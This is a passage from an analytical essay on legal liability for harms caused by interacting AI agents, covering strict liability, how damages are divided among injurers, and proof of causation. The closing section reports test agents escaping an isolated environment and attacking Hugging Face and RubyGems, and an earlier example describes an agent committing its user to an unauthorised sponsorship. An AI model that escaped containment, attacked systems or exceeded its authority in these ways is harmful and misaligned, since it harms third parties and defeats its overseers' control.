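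The size of the allowance is much harder to determine. In an earlier model by Karni and Vierø, someone who learns of a new possibility scales down all the old probabilities by the same factor. Suppose a deployer assigns 90% to no loss, 9% to a small loss and 1% to a large one, then discovers a fourth outcome and assigns it 10%. The old figures become 81%, 8.1% and 0.9%. The model does not determine whether the new outcome should get 10%, 1% or 40%. Chakravarty and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that the results of different activities are independent, but one cannot assume this about interacting agents.

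A deployer could instead make an allowance for unforeseen harms based on its industry's record of them. This would give it a reason to hold reserves and run fewer agents. But the record for AI agents is short, and a few years without incident would be weak evidence about rare disasters. The allowance also wouldn't help the deployer choose specific precautions, so it would make deployers more cautious without making them much better at predicting harms.

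Chakravarty and colleagues think negligence has an advantage once a new kind of accident has happened. Under either rule, the lawsuit makes everyone aware that such harm is possible. Under negligence, the court also announces a new standard of care, from which other firms can learn something about the updated risk. Strictly liable firms must work out that risk themselves. This advantage depends on the court getting the standard right, as the researchers assume in their model. After the first crash between trading agents, a court would have only one event from which to estimate the chance of another, so it might spread a mistaken standard to the whole industry. Publishing accident reports would spread information under strict liability too, without requiring a judge to decide how much care was enough.

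Economists disagree about whether strict liability or negligence is better when people know the possible outcomes but not the odds. Chakravarty and colleagues report two papers that favour negligence. They also report that Luigi Franzoni (2017) favours strict liability where the injurer minds uncertainty less than the victim and can estimate the risk more precisely, but favours negligence where the harm spreads over very many victims. His view would support strict liability when a large company's delivery robot hits a pedestrian, but negligence for a market-wide crash.

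### How the law treats unforeseeable harm

Even under strict liability, existing law often does not make people pay for unforeseeable harm. American courts commonly apply a scope-of-risk rule, which limits liability to the kinds of harm that made the conduct wrongful or the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), a company's blasting frightened mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their young. Blasters are strictly liable for damage from flying rocks and shaken buildings, but the Supreme Court of Washington held that this liability did not cover the mink, because the risk of frightening nervous animals is not what makes blasting dangerous.

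English law took a similar position in *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994). Solvent from a tannery had seeped into a water company's borehole. The House of Lords held that even under the strict rule for dangerous things escaping from land, a defendant is liable only if it could have foreseen the type of damage. The tannery could not have foreseen it, so it did not have to pay.

A deployer could use the same argument after an emergent accident, and its success would depend on how broadly the court described the risk. Anyone can foresee that agents will sometimes interact badly, even if nobody may have foreseen that one firm's pricing agent would set off another's ordering agent on a particular morning. *Acting with AI* discusses a similar suggestion that AI failures are foreseeable as a class even when the specific failure isn't. It accepts that this helps to establish a duty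 of care, but objects that it doesn't settle how to divide fault among several parties.

Other bodies of law raise the same difficulty. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests borrowing from the law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf. But it notes that the American Restatement of that law limits liability to foreseeable harm, and doubts whether this limit suits unpredictable AI agents. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that tort law can usually assign responsibility if the user controls what the AI does or the manufacturer can foresee it. With autonomous agents, both conditions may fail.

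The EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985 makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products but gives them a development-risk defence. A manufacturer does not have to pay if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge, when it put the product into circulation, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is demanding because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997) that it refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew or what was usual in its industry. Member states could remove the defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did.

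A new directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software and keeps the defence, but also counts knowledge that becomes available while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A developer that keeps updating its model therefore can't rely only on what was known at launch. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider, among other things, the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with it. A harmful interaction that nobody could expect may therefore not make the product defective at all, in which case the manufacturer wouldn't need the defence.

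The directive would be a poor substitute for the proposal in any case, because it applies mainly to manufacturers and usually excludes firms that only deploy an agent. It also compensates individuals for harms such as injury and damage to private property, and does not cover a company's trading losses.

A law that made deployers strictly liable would therefore have to specify whether they can plead that the harm was unforeseeable. If they can, a court must again decide what someone could have predicted, and deployers lose much of their reason to run fewer agents or install shut-offs against unknown dangers. If they can't, some will pay for accidents that no research would have revealed. The case for refusing the plea is fairly strong when bystanders are injured, because deployers can reduce even unforeseeable losses by capping spending, keeping spare capacity and reducing activity. The law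 could still limit liability by listing the kinds of damage it covers, such as injury and property damage, which a court can identify without deciding whether anyone could have foreseen them.

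## How should damages be divided when several parties' systems interact?

When two firms' purchasing agents prompt each other to buy up a supplier's entire stock, under strict liability both firms owe damages to the customers who go without. The law must then set each firm's share, which affects how much each spends on preventing such accidents. Shavell's basic model has only one injurer, so it can't be used to determine those shares.

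To see how much this matters, suppose two deployers each run one purchasing agent, and the agents together may harm outsiders. If neither deployer takes precautions, the expected harm is 100, such as a 1 in 10 chance of a loss of 1,000. Each deployer can fit a limiter, software that caps what its agent may order, at a cost of 30. Assume that an injured person can prove whose agents took part, that both deployers can pay damages, and that the deployers don't bargain with each other beforehand. The table shows the total spent on limiters plus the remaining expected harm for three ways the limiters might work.

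| How the limiters work | No limiter | One limiter | Two limiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each removes 50 of the harm | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| One is enough to remove it all | 100 | 30 | 60 |
| Only the two together remove it | 100 | 130 | 60 |

Society is best off with one limiter if one is enough, and with two limiters otherwise.

### When each limiter removes half of the harm

Suppose the court splits the damages equally. Without limiters, each deployer expects to pay 50. A deployer that fits one cuts the total harm by 50 but its own bill by only 25, so it would spend 30 to save 25. This is true whether or not the other deployer has a limiter. Neither therefore fits one, and the total cost is 100 instead of the 60 it would be if both did. Legal scholars call this dilution of liability.

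Unequal shares don't solve the problem. A deployer will pay 30 for a limiter that prevents 50 of harm only if it bears at least 60% of the damages, and two deployers can't both bear 60%. The best fixed split assigns at least 60% to one deployer, so only that deployer fits a limiter and the total cost is 80.

If each deployer must instead pay for the whole harm, the two together would pay twice what the victims lost. A limiter that costs 30 then saves its owner 50 in damages, so both deployers fit one, the harm disappears, and neither pays damages.

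In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström found the general version of this problem in teams of workers who share what they produce. Each worker bears the full burden of extra effort but receives only part of the extra output, so everyone works too little. He concluded that the remedy is a scheme, run by someone outside the team, in which payments to the workers don't have to add up to the value of what the team produces.

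Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out a short proof, which works for damages too. Let sᵢ(H) be the amount that deployer i pays when the total harm is H. For a deployer to have the right incentive, an extra dollar of harm must cost it a full dollar:

sᵢ′(H) = 1 for every deployer i

With n deployers, these rates add up to n. But if the deployers together pay exactly H, the rates must add up to 1, so both conditions can hold only when there is a single deployer. Border calls this a fake proof because it covers only rules under which payments change smoothly with harm, and he then gives a better one. In the example, the result holds for any rule that splits the harm exactly. Going from one limiter to two lowers the total damages by 50. For both deployers to want a limiter, each must lose at least 30 by going without, so their combined losses must be at least 60, which is more than the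 50 there is to divide.

This result concerns payments that depend only on the total harm. If a court can also see who took care, it can use a rule that Guttel, Procaccia and Winter propose in *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*. Under this rule, only the negligent injurers share the damages, or everyone who caused the harm does if nobody was negligent. In the example, a deployer then fits a limiter because it pays 30 for the limiter and no damages, instead of 50. The other deployer now faces the remaining 50 alone, so it fits one too. But the court must decide what each deployer should have done, and strict liability was supposed to make that inquiry into negligence unnecessary.

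### When one limiter is enough

If a single limiter removes all the harm, equal shares give two deployers enough reason to fit one but don't determine which of them should. Each will fit a limiter if it expects the other to do nothing, since the limiter costs 30 and its share of the damages would be 50, but not if it expects the other to act. Each would prefer the other to pay, so both may wait.

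Suppose neither party can tell what the other will do, and each has a 40% chance of fitting a limiter. Neither can then gain by changing its odds, because a limiter costs 30 and going without one also costs 30 on average, given a 60% chance that the other party goes without too and each pays 50. There is a 36% chance that neither fits a limiter and a 16% chance that both do. The average total cost is 60, twice the minimum.

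The outcome is worse with four deployers, because each would pay only 25 in damages. A limiter costs 30, so nobody fits one, even though a single limiter would prevent harm of 100. *Tortfest* (Dillbary, 2013) illustrates this dilution with four bystanders, any of whom could prevent $100 of harm by spending $60. Each expects to pay only $25 in damages, so none of them acts. With fifty bystanders, none would spend more than $2. In a market with hundreds of deployers, strict liability could therefore create almost no incentive to take care, at least for harms that any one of them could have prevented.

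Dillbary reports that earlier scholars wanted the law to hold one conspicuous party liable for all the damages. That party could be whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply, but even an arbitrary choice, such as the tallest bystander, might work. In the example, a deployer that knows beforehand that it will have to pay the full 100 fits a limiter without waiting for another deployer to act. This is another reason to name the liable party in advance. However, making one deployer pay everything is hard to defend as fair if all the deployers were equally able to act.

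Charging every deployer the full 100 helps less here, because each can still hope that another will act. By the same reasoning as before, two deployers would each fit a limiter with 70% probability, so the chance that neither does falls from 36% to 9%. With four deployers, the chance that none does is about 20%.

### When prevention takes both limiters

If one limiter alone achieves nothing, each deployer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Under equal shares, a deployer whose counterpart has no limiter would spend 30 on its own and still owe 50, so it doesn't fit one. If the counterpart has a limiter, the deployer can avoid owing 50 by spending 30, so it fits one too. It is therefore stable for both to fit limiters or for neither to, because neither deployer can gain by changing its choice alone. If each expects the other not to fit one, they can stay at a total cost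 of 100 indefinitely.

No fixed division of the damages rules out the bad outcome, in which neither deployer fits a limiter, because a limiter fitted by only one of them costs 30 and leaves the damages at 100. A lopsided division makes things worse, because a deployer that bears less than 30% of the damages won't fit a limiter even if the other does. Charging each deployer for the whole harm doesn't help either, since a deployer that fitted a limiter alone would pay 130 instead of 100.

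Dividing damages according to conduct can remove this problem. If the deployer without a limiter must pay everything, the first to fit one pays 30 instead of 50, and the second follows to avoid paying 100. Otherwise the deployers need a way to act together, such as a contract or a marketplace that admits only agents with limiters. A regulator could also require limiters, but it would have to know that they work.

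Economists who study pollution face the same difficulty. Segerson and Wu (2006) studied voluntary cleanup backed by the threat of a tax on total pollution. They found that the cheapest cleanup may be only one of several stable outcomes, depending on how the tax is designed and whether the government can apply it retroactively.

### Joint and several liability

Under several liability, the victim collects from each deployer only that deployer's share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything from either one. This differs from making each deployer pay for the whole harm, because the victim recovers only once and a deployer that pays more than its share can sue the other for the excess. Guttel and Leshem (2014), in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability*, point out that after these contribution suits, each injurer has paid the same as it would have under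 several liability.

In the example, a victim might collect 100 from the richer deployer, which would then recover 50 from the other. Since both expect to end up paying 50, neither installs a limiter that would remove half of the harm. The choice between the two rules therefore has little effect on care if everyone can pay, but it matters a great deal when one deployer is insolvent. Giving both deployers the full incentive to take care would require making each pay for the whole harm, forbidding contribution suits, and deciding who keeps the second payment.

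Courts often divide damages by comparing how risky each party's conduct was, which gives the more careful party a smaller share. This rewards care, but not necessarily by the right amount. Guttel and Leshem consider a product with two components from different manufacturers, which injures consumers only if both components are defective. A component has a 2 in 3 chance of being defective if its manufacturer is careless and a 1 in 3 chance if its manufacturer is careful. An injury does 90 of harm, so the expected harm is 40 if both manufacturers are careless, 20 if one is careful and 10 if both are. Care costs each manufacturer 16, so the total cost is lowest, at 36, when exactly one takes care.

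Yet neither manufacturer takes care. If both are careless, each expects to pay 20. If only one takes care, it might bear a third of the damages, in line with its lower chance of a defect. It would then pay 6.67 in damages and 16 for care, a total of 22.67. The careless manufacturer gets part of the benefit of that care, because its expected damages fall from 20 to 13.33.

### When sharing leads to too much care

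The same way of dividing damages can also make firms spend too much on care. Suppose that the product injures consumers if either component is defective. Expected harm is now 80 if both manufacturers are careless, 70 if one is careful and 50 if both are. Care still costs 16 each, so the combined cost of harm and care is lowest when neither manufacturer takes care.

If both manufacturers are careless, each pays 40. If only one takes care, it pays 16 for precautions plus a third of the 70 in damages, or 39.33, so it takes care. The other would then pay two thirds of the damages, or 46.67, so it takes care too and pays 16 for precautions plus 25 in damages. Each ends up paying 41, more than if neither had taken care, because they spent money on precautions partly to shift damages onto each other. Guttel and Leshem show that this happens more generally when one party's precautions make the other's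 more effective.

Guttel, Procaccia and Winter found a version of the problem that does not depend on how the court divides damages. Two factories discharge waste into a lake, and the waste from either one alone would cause the full harm of 10. Each can stop its own discharge with a filter that costs 6, but two filters cost 12, so it would be cheaper to leave the lake polluted. If neither factory has a filter, they share the damages and pay 5 each. If one installs a filter, it causes no harm and owes nothing, so the other would have to pay the whole 10 and buys a filter too. There are again two stable outcomes, one where both factories have filters and one where neither does, but now the wasteful outcome is the one where both do.

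If the filters cost 4 and 8, only the wasteful outcome remains, in which both factories install filters. The first factory always prefers paying 4 for a filter to paying 5 or more in damages, and the second then prefers paying 8 for a filter to paying 10 in damages. Guttel and colleagues explain that changing the shares would not help, because shares matter only if both factories are liable, and a factory that installs a filter is no longer liable.

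They suggest an "excessive-care defence". If one factory could show that the second had taken more care than was worthwhile, the two would share the damages as if the second had not taken the excessive care. The second factory would then expect to pay 5 and would have no reason to buy a filter for 6. As with their rule for negligent injurers, the court would have to know how much care was worthwhile.

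Deployers would face this pressure only if a precaution released them from liability. A factory with a filter no longer contributes to the accident, but a purchasing agent with a limiter still trades with the other agent and may still be a cause of any resulting harm. A law that excused every deployer with an approved limiter would create the pressure, and whether that was useful or wasteful would depend on whether limiters were worth their cost.

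Diluting liability can prevent wasteful spending on precautions. Dillbary describes campers near a cabin worth $90, each of whom must spend $40 to avoid starting a fire that could destroy it. Two campers would each pay $45 in damages, so both take care, at a total cost of $80. Three campers would each pay only $30, so none takes care, which avoids spending $120 to protect a $90 cabin. Similarly, if preventing harm of 100 required four limiters at 30 each, equal shares of 25 would lead all four deployers to go without them, rightly, since the limiters would cost 120 in total.

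### Charging every deployer for the total

Regulators of water pollution have long faced a problem like that of a court dividing damages among many deployers. They can measure the pollution in a river but not how much came from each farm. Segerson (1988), in *Uncertainty and incentives for nonpoint pollution control*, proposed charging every polluter for the entire excess when pollution is above the socially optimal level, and paying every polluter a subsidy for the entire shortfall when it is below.

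Suppose that each limiter reduces expected harm by 50, and that the agents cause another 20 that would cost too much to prevent. Expected harm is then 120 without limiters, 70 with one and 20 with two. The best level is 20, and under Segerson's scheme each deployer pays the full excess over that level, which is 100 without limiters, 50 with one and nothing with two. Fitting a limiter therefore saves a deployer 50, so each deployer fits one.

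However, the subsidy gives the parties a reason to spend too much on preventing harm. Suppose a shared monitoring service costs 30 and would remove the last 20 of harm, so buying it would waste 10. Neither party would buy it alone for a subsidy of 20, but together they would receive 40, so they would buy it.

Cooter and Porat (2007), in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, propose making each participant liable for all the harm above a target, with no subsidy when harm falls below it. In one of their illustrations, five factories together emit 600 units of pollution and the target is 500. If they carry on as before, each factory must pay for 100 units. They cut back to 500 instead, and none of them pays. The authorities don't need to find out what each factory did.

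Another of their examples is closer to a hand-over between two firms' AI systems. One hospital diagnoses melanoma and sends its patients to a second hospital for treatment. Twenty percent of the patients die, but only 15% would if both hospitals followed best practice. Nobody can tell whether late diagnosis or poor treatment is to blame, so both hospitals pay for the excess deaths, and each has a reason to help the other improve. They might also improve their results by turning away the sickest patients, just as deployers might refuse difficult customers or unfamiliar counterparties.

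The main difficulty for the liability proposal is setting the target, because someone must know how much harm would remain if every deployer took the right amount of care. Cooter and Porat suppose that officials can work this out by examining the designs of the factories. For interacting agents, officials would have to forecast what the systems will do together, which is the task the proposal was meant to take away from regulators. They would need only one figure for a whole market rather than a rule for each firm, but nobody has that figure.

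The effect of a wrong target depends on whether it is too high or too low. If the regulator sets the target at 70 instead of 20, one limiter is enough to meet it, and the second deployer has no reason to fit another. If the target is zero, both deployers still fit limiters, because each limiter saves its owner 50. But each also owes 20 for harm that isn't worth preventing, and together they would gain by buying the monitoring service. Cooter and Porat conclude that too strict a target preserves each firm's individual incentive to take precautions but gives the firms a strong reason to collude.

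A regulator that can't forecast could therefore deliberately set the target at zero. Each deployer would then pay for the whole harm, and nobody would have to predict anything. Cooter and Porat reject this rule because it would keep too many firms out of the industry. If five factories each do 100 of harm at the best level of care, each would owe 500. To keep the right number of factories in the industry, the government would have to pay each one a subsidy of 400, which it would need a forecast to calculate.

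Their preferred rule errs the other way. Too many factories open, because those that meet the target pay nothing for the harm they still do. Cooter and Porat would correct this with a tax on participating, equal to the harm each participant does when taking the right amount of care, but setting that tax again requires a forecast.

Cooter and Porat measure a participant's harm by how much the total would fall if it stayed away. For a factory, this is only the harm from its own smoke. With emergent harm, where two agents do 20 of harm only in combination, the total falls by the full 20 if either one stays away. The right price for each deployer to enter a market where strangers' agents interact is therefore the full 20.

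Making each owner pay for the full harm is excessive when their agents deal with each other by choice. Suppose a trade between two agents is worth 15 to each owner and does 20 of expected harm to outsiders. The trade is worthwhile because the owners' combined gain of 30 exceeds the harm. But if each owner must pay 20, each loses 5 and the trade won't happen.

Charging everyone for the total also means that one careless deployer raises every other deployer's bill. Cooter and Porat acknowledge that a firm could threaten to cause harm to intimidate the rest, for example to keep competitors out. They think such threats are seldom believable, because carrying one out would cost the firm money too. According to the abstract of *Nonpoint source pollution taxes and excessive tax burden*, a tax on total emissions works only if firms recognise that their own decisions affect the total. A retailer with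 one agent among thousands may not recognise this, so charging everyone for the total may not work when many firms are involved.

When the rule works well, the deployers meet the target of 20 and owe nothing, so victims bear the remaining 20 of harm. Cooter and Porat see this partly as an advantage, because people who bear their own losses have a reason to protect themselves. But strict liability is meant to compensate victims however careful the deployer was, so in this respect the rule is closer to negligence.

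### Damages paid to the state

When deployers' systems harm each other rather than outsiders, ordinary strict liability may add no incentive to reduce risk. Shavell (2020) made this argument about collisions between fully autonomous cars in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*.

In his example, two cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the accident costs society $50,000. Without liability, each owner bears $25,000. Under strict liability, each pays the other $25,000 and receives $25,000, so the threat of damages doesn't change the $25,000 that each stands to lose.

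Holding the manufacturers liable instead, as many commentators would, fails for the same reason in Shavell's model. Each manufacturer pays for the damage its car does to the other car and recovers the money by charging its customers a fee per mile. The other manufacturer compensates those customers for their own losses, but they pay the same amount in fees. Manufacturers have no new reason to build safer cars, because even without liability their customers would want protection against their own $25,000 losses.

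For example, a safer car might cost $1,000 more and prevent an average of 0.025 accidents a year. At $50,000 an accident, this is worth $1,250 to society. The buyer saves only $625 under no liability, strict liability for owners or strict liability for manufacturers, and so chooses the less safe car.

Shavell would have each owner or manufacturer pay the damages to the state. An owner would then bear $25,000 of his own loss, which nobody reimburses, and another $25,000 for the other owner's loss, either directly or through the mileage fee. The full $50,000 affects his decision, so he buys the safer car and travels only the miles that are worth their risk. The state only has to observe accidents and measure the losses, without setting a target.

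Two deployers whose agents damage each other's business are in the same position. If they share an expected harm of 100 equally, a limiter that removes half of the harm saves its owner 25, with or without ordinary strict liability. If they pay damages to the state, it saves its owner 50, so both install one. Shavell's result is much less relevant to a delivery robot that hits a pedestrian. Without liability, the deployer would bear none of the pedestrian's loss, so ordinary strict liability does change its incentives. Shavell expects only a modest gain from his scheme in such cases.

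The scheme also depends on the parties being strangers who make their decisions separately. If they decided together, they would spend too much on safety and travel too little, because a $50,000 accident would cost them $100,000 between them. The same would be true of a company that owned both cars, or a retailer whose own agents collided with each other, unless the law exempted accidents within one firm.

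Concealment is a more serious problem. After a collision, the two owners could save $50,000 between them by not reporting it, and neither would receive any damages for coming forward. Shavell thinks this is manageable for autonomous cars because electronic systems will record their movements and the state can require reports. He is unsure whether the scheme should extend to other accidents, where concealment would be harder to prevent. AI agents can keep detailed logs, but the deployers who would gain by hiding the accident usually hold them. The state would have to require access to the logs or rely on the platform where the agents interacted.

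Victims receive nothing under the scheme. Shavell does not consider this a flaw, since people can insure themselves against injury and property damage. That argument is reasonable for car owners but weaker for people without such insurance.

The law professor Gerhard Wagner calls the scheme "outlandish" and thinks lawmakers are very unlikely to adopt it. In a two-page conference abstract, *Double Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he traces the idea to a 1990 paper in which Jörg Finsinger and Mark Pauly proposed that both parties to an accident should be liable for the full loss and that the state should collect the damages. If this is right, Wagner writes, liability systems have developed in the wrong direction for more than two thousand years, since their basic feature is that one party compensates another. He finds a system of public fines easier to imagine. He asks whether the argument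 is economically sound but does not identify an error in it.

The long history of compensation is weak evidence against Shavell's mathematics. For most of that time, courts relied on victims to report accidents, and victims would have had little reason to do so if the damages went to the treasury. The history is better evidence of what a legal system can enforce without automatic records.

When agents harm outsiders, the law could give each deployer the full incentive to prevent harm and still compensate the victims, because Holmström's result requires only that the deployers together pay more than the harm. If two agents do 50 of harm to a bystander, each deployer could pay 50, with one payment going to the bystander and the other to the state. The bystander would then have a reason to report the accident. The deployers would still have a reason to collude, and the double charge would still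 discourage some worthwhile dealings between agents, but nobody would have to predict how much harm is optimal.

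## Can an injured person prove who caused the harm?

Strict liability spares an injured person from proving that a deployer was careless, but she must still prove that the deployer's system caused her injury. That is easy if a delivery robot runs into her, but much harder if several companies' agents passed a task along before something went wrong.

Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes a chain in which company X's agent hands a task to company Y's, which calls company Z's, and the combination causes harm. Suppose X sells swimming-pool supplies, Y is a haulier and Z runs a warehouse. X's agent asks Y's to deliver some drums of pool chlorine, giving the brand name but not the chemical. Y's agent asks Z's to store the drums overnight and gives their size and weight. Z's agent assigns them to the nearest free bay, next to some acid cleaner. Containers of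 both leak, the mixture gives off chlorine gas, and a neighbour ends up in hospital. Each agent did the job its owner had set, and none would have caused the accident alone.

The neighbour knows where the gas came from, so she will probably sue Z. Z will reply that its agent received only a size and a weight. She may then have trouble finding X, and X may not know it was involved. Srinivasan notes that a deployer may not know which agents acted on its behalf further down the chain.

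### Where the usual rules fail

Courts usually begin with but-for causation, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Under strict liability, the relevant conduct is running the agent. The leak would not have happened if any one of the three agents had been switched off, so the neighbour can satisfy the test against X, Y and Z. But the test also covers companies that hardly seem responsible. If Y's agent stored the drums because a fourth company's agent had forecast snow, the forecaster is a but-for cause too. Courts often exclude remote causes by asking what the defendant could have foreseen, but strict liability was supposed to make that question unnecessary.

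Negligence makes the but-for test harder to satisfy, because the neighbour must show that more care would have prevented the leak. That means showing that Z's agent would have kept the drums away from the acid if Y's agent had named the chemical. An agent that runs on a language model may respond differently each time, so even perfect re-runs give only a probability. If Z's agent separated the drums in 40 of 100 re-runs in which Y's agent named the chemical, the leak would probably have happened anyway. The neighbour would then lose against Y, although Y's omission made the leak more likely.

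When many parties contribute to a harm, no one may meet the but-for test. Suppose 300 deployers' agents each send 50 requests to a hospital's appointment system one morning, and the system fails if it receives more than 10,000. The total is 15,000, so the system would still have failed if any one deployer had sent nothing, and no deployer is a but-for cause. Courts have long dealt with a small version of this problem, in which two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Many courts treat each fire as a cause because it was a substantial factor in the loss. The American Law Institute, whose restatements of US law guide judges, also counts contributors that were sufficient only in combination, but it excuses trivial contributions. Each deployer sent a third of one percent of the requests, so all 300 might avoid liability. If they did, strict liability would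 not discourage excessive activity here, although doing so is its clearest advantage over negligence.

The neighbour might instead sue the companies that built the agents. Under the component-parts rule, the maker of a sound part is not liable when somebody else builds it into a dangerous product, unless the maker was substantially involved in the integration. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court used similar reasoning to hold that companies that had made pumps and valves for warships were not liable for asbestos in other suppliers' parts. It made an exception for a manufacturer that participates substantially in creating a harmful combined use of the products. The developers of Y's and Z's agents would say that they did not participate in this way.

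That leaves the developer of X's agent as the assembler. But Srinivasan points out that this developer never chose the other parts, because the agents selected one another while running. A court could reasonably answer that building an agent that engages unfamiliar agents without checking them is a design choice. It would then have to decide whether that design was reasonable, which is mostly a negligence question in US product law.

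Vicarious liability, under which employers are liable for their employees' actions, doesn't solve the problem either. The law holds a company at least as responsible for its own software as for its staff. Under the American restatement of agency law, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it, according to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Dickinson Wright. A company therefore can't disown its agent as if it were a disobedient employee. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own wrong answer.

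However, Y's agent is Y's instrument, not X's. X is more like a homeowner who hires a roofing firm, and people who hire independent contractors usually don't have to pay for accidents the contractors cause. Nobody at X authorised the hand-over to Z either.

Even a company's responsibility for its own agent may be open to argument. An employer can escape liability if an employee abandoned the job for his own purposes, which lawyers call a frolic. *Acting with AI* applies this idea to agents that drift from their task, and combines it with strict product liability for the system. Other cases are harder to classify. In one of the paper's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised it to contact people, but it is arguable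 whether that included offering them money. A strict liability statute could end such arguments by making each deployer liable for whatever its own agent does. The statute would still have to specify whether a deployer is also liable for what another deployer's agent does.

### When nobody can identify the cause

Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules of proof for victims who could not identify the person who hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Both had used the same kind of shot, so he could not prove whose it was. The California Supreme Court held both of them liable unless one could show that he was not responsible.

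That rule is for alternative causes, since only one hunter's shot hit the eye. A combination of agents caused the chlorine leak, so looking for a single culprit would be a mistake. The rule would fit better if two deployers' agents had each sent a faulty command to a factory and only one had taken effect. But the court thought it fair to make the hunters prove their innocence because both had been careless, whereas a strictly liable deployer may have done nothing wrong. If 200 deployers had agents connected to the factory that morning, the rule would require 199 uninvolved companies to prove that they had nothing to do with the accident.

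Another California case depends less on blame than on who has the evidence. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious, the court let him call on all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain what had happened or face an inference of negligence. Victims of interacting agents are in a similar position because the deployers hold the records. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior argues that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data. That inference identifies the defendant when only one car is involved. The leak shows only that something went wrong among three companies' agents, so a court would have to call on all three, though they had never worked as a team as the hospital staff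 had.

Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Pregnant women had taken a drug called DES to prevent miscarriage, and some of their daughters developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made the drug, and the daughters could not find out which company's pills their mothers had taken. The California Supreme Court allowed them to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay a share of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills in question.

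The companies had all used the same formula, so sales were a reasonable measure of the risk each had created. AI agents are rarely so interchangeable. An agent that compares hotel prices is much less dangerous than one that moves chemicals, even if both run on the same model. In *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Association* (1997), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania refused to extend market-share liability to lead paint, partly because the paints differed in how much harm they could do. Market-share liability would suit the hospital's appointment system better, because each request burdens the system about equally. If a patient misses urgent treatment and the damages are $300,000, each of the 300 deployers could owe $1,000. The hospital would need to know only how many requests each deployer had sent.

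Joint liability for indivisible harm fits the chlorine leak best. In *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co.* (1952), two companies' pipelines spilled salt water, and in one case oil as well, into the same lake and killed the fish. The Supreme Court of Texas held that if several wrongdoers produce an injury that nobody can divide among them, the victim can recover full damages from any of them. The neighbour breathed in a single cloud of gas, so under this rule she would have to show that each company she sued had contributed to it, but not how much. The companies could argue about their shares later.

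Many US states have since restricted joint liability. In 1986, California voters approved a measure under which defendants who share the fault remain jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share for pain and suffering. Courts must then decide what percentage of the fault belongs to each defendant, and Srinivasan objects that they have no basis for doing so without a record of the agents' exchanges.

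She suggests that legislators set the rule in advance. Her options include joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. If the rule covered deployers instead, the equivalent presumption would be against X, whose agent started the chain. The neighbour would have to trace the drums back to X before she could use it, but she already knows where Z is. A presumption against the last deployer would therefore be much easier for victims to use, even if it made Z pay first for an error that began elsewhere.

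### When one company owns all the agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack. A court deciding who should pay doesn't need to know which agent stole which password, because OpenAI owned them all. If each agent had belonged to a different company, Hugging Face would have had to work out which agents took part and trace hundreds of owners. Many owners would then have argued that their agent's part was trivial.

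Even with one owner, finding out who was responsible took time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own tests about five days later after searching its internal logs, according to Clubic's *Première cyberattaque menée par un agent autonome*. Clubic compares those logs to an aircraft's black box, which goes to investigators after a crash, but here OpenAI alone decided what to show.

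Another attack, in May 2026, forced RubyGems, a registry of software packages, to suspend new sign-ups. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some of the packages had "oai" in their names, and that OpenAI was investigating. Victims of other attacks can't count on finding such clues.

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences (Jacobs, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed the first lawsuit on 29 September under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. It seeks a court order against further unauthorised access (Lotz,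 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The harm LASST claims for itself is the staff time it spent educating regulators and the public about the attack (The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, and seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public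 Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

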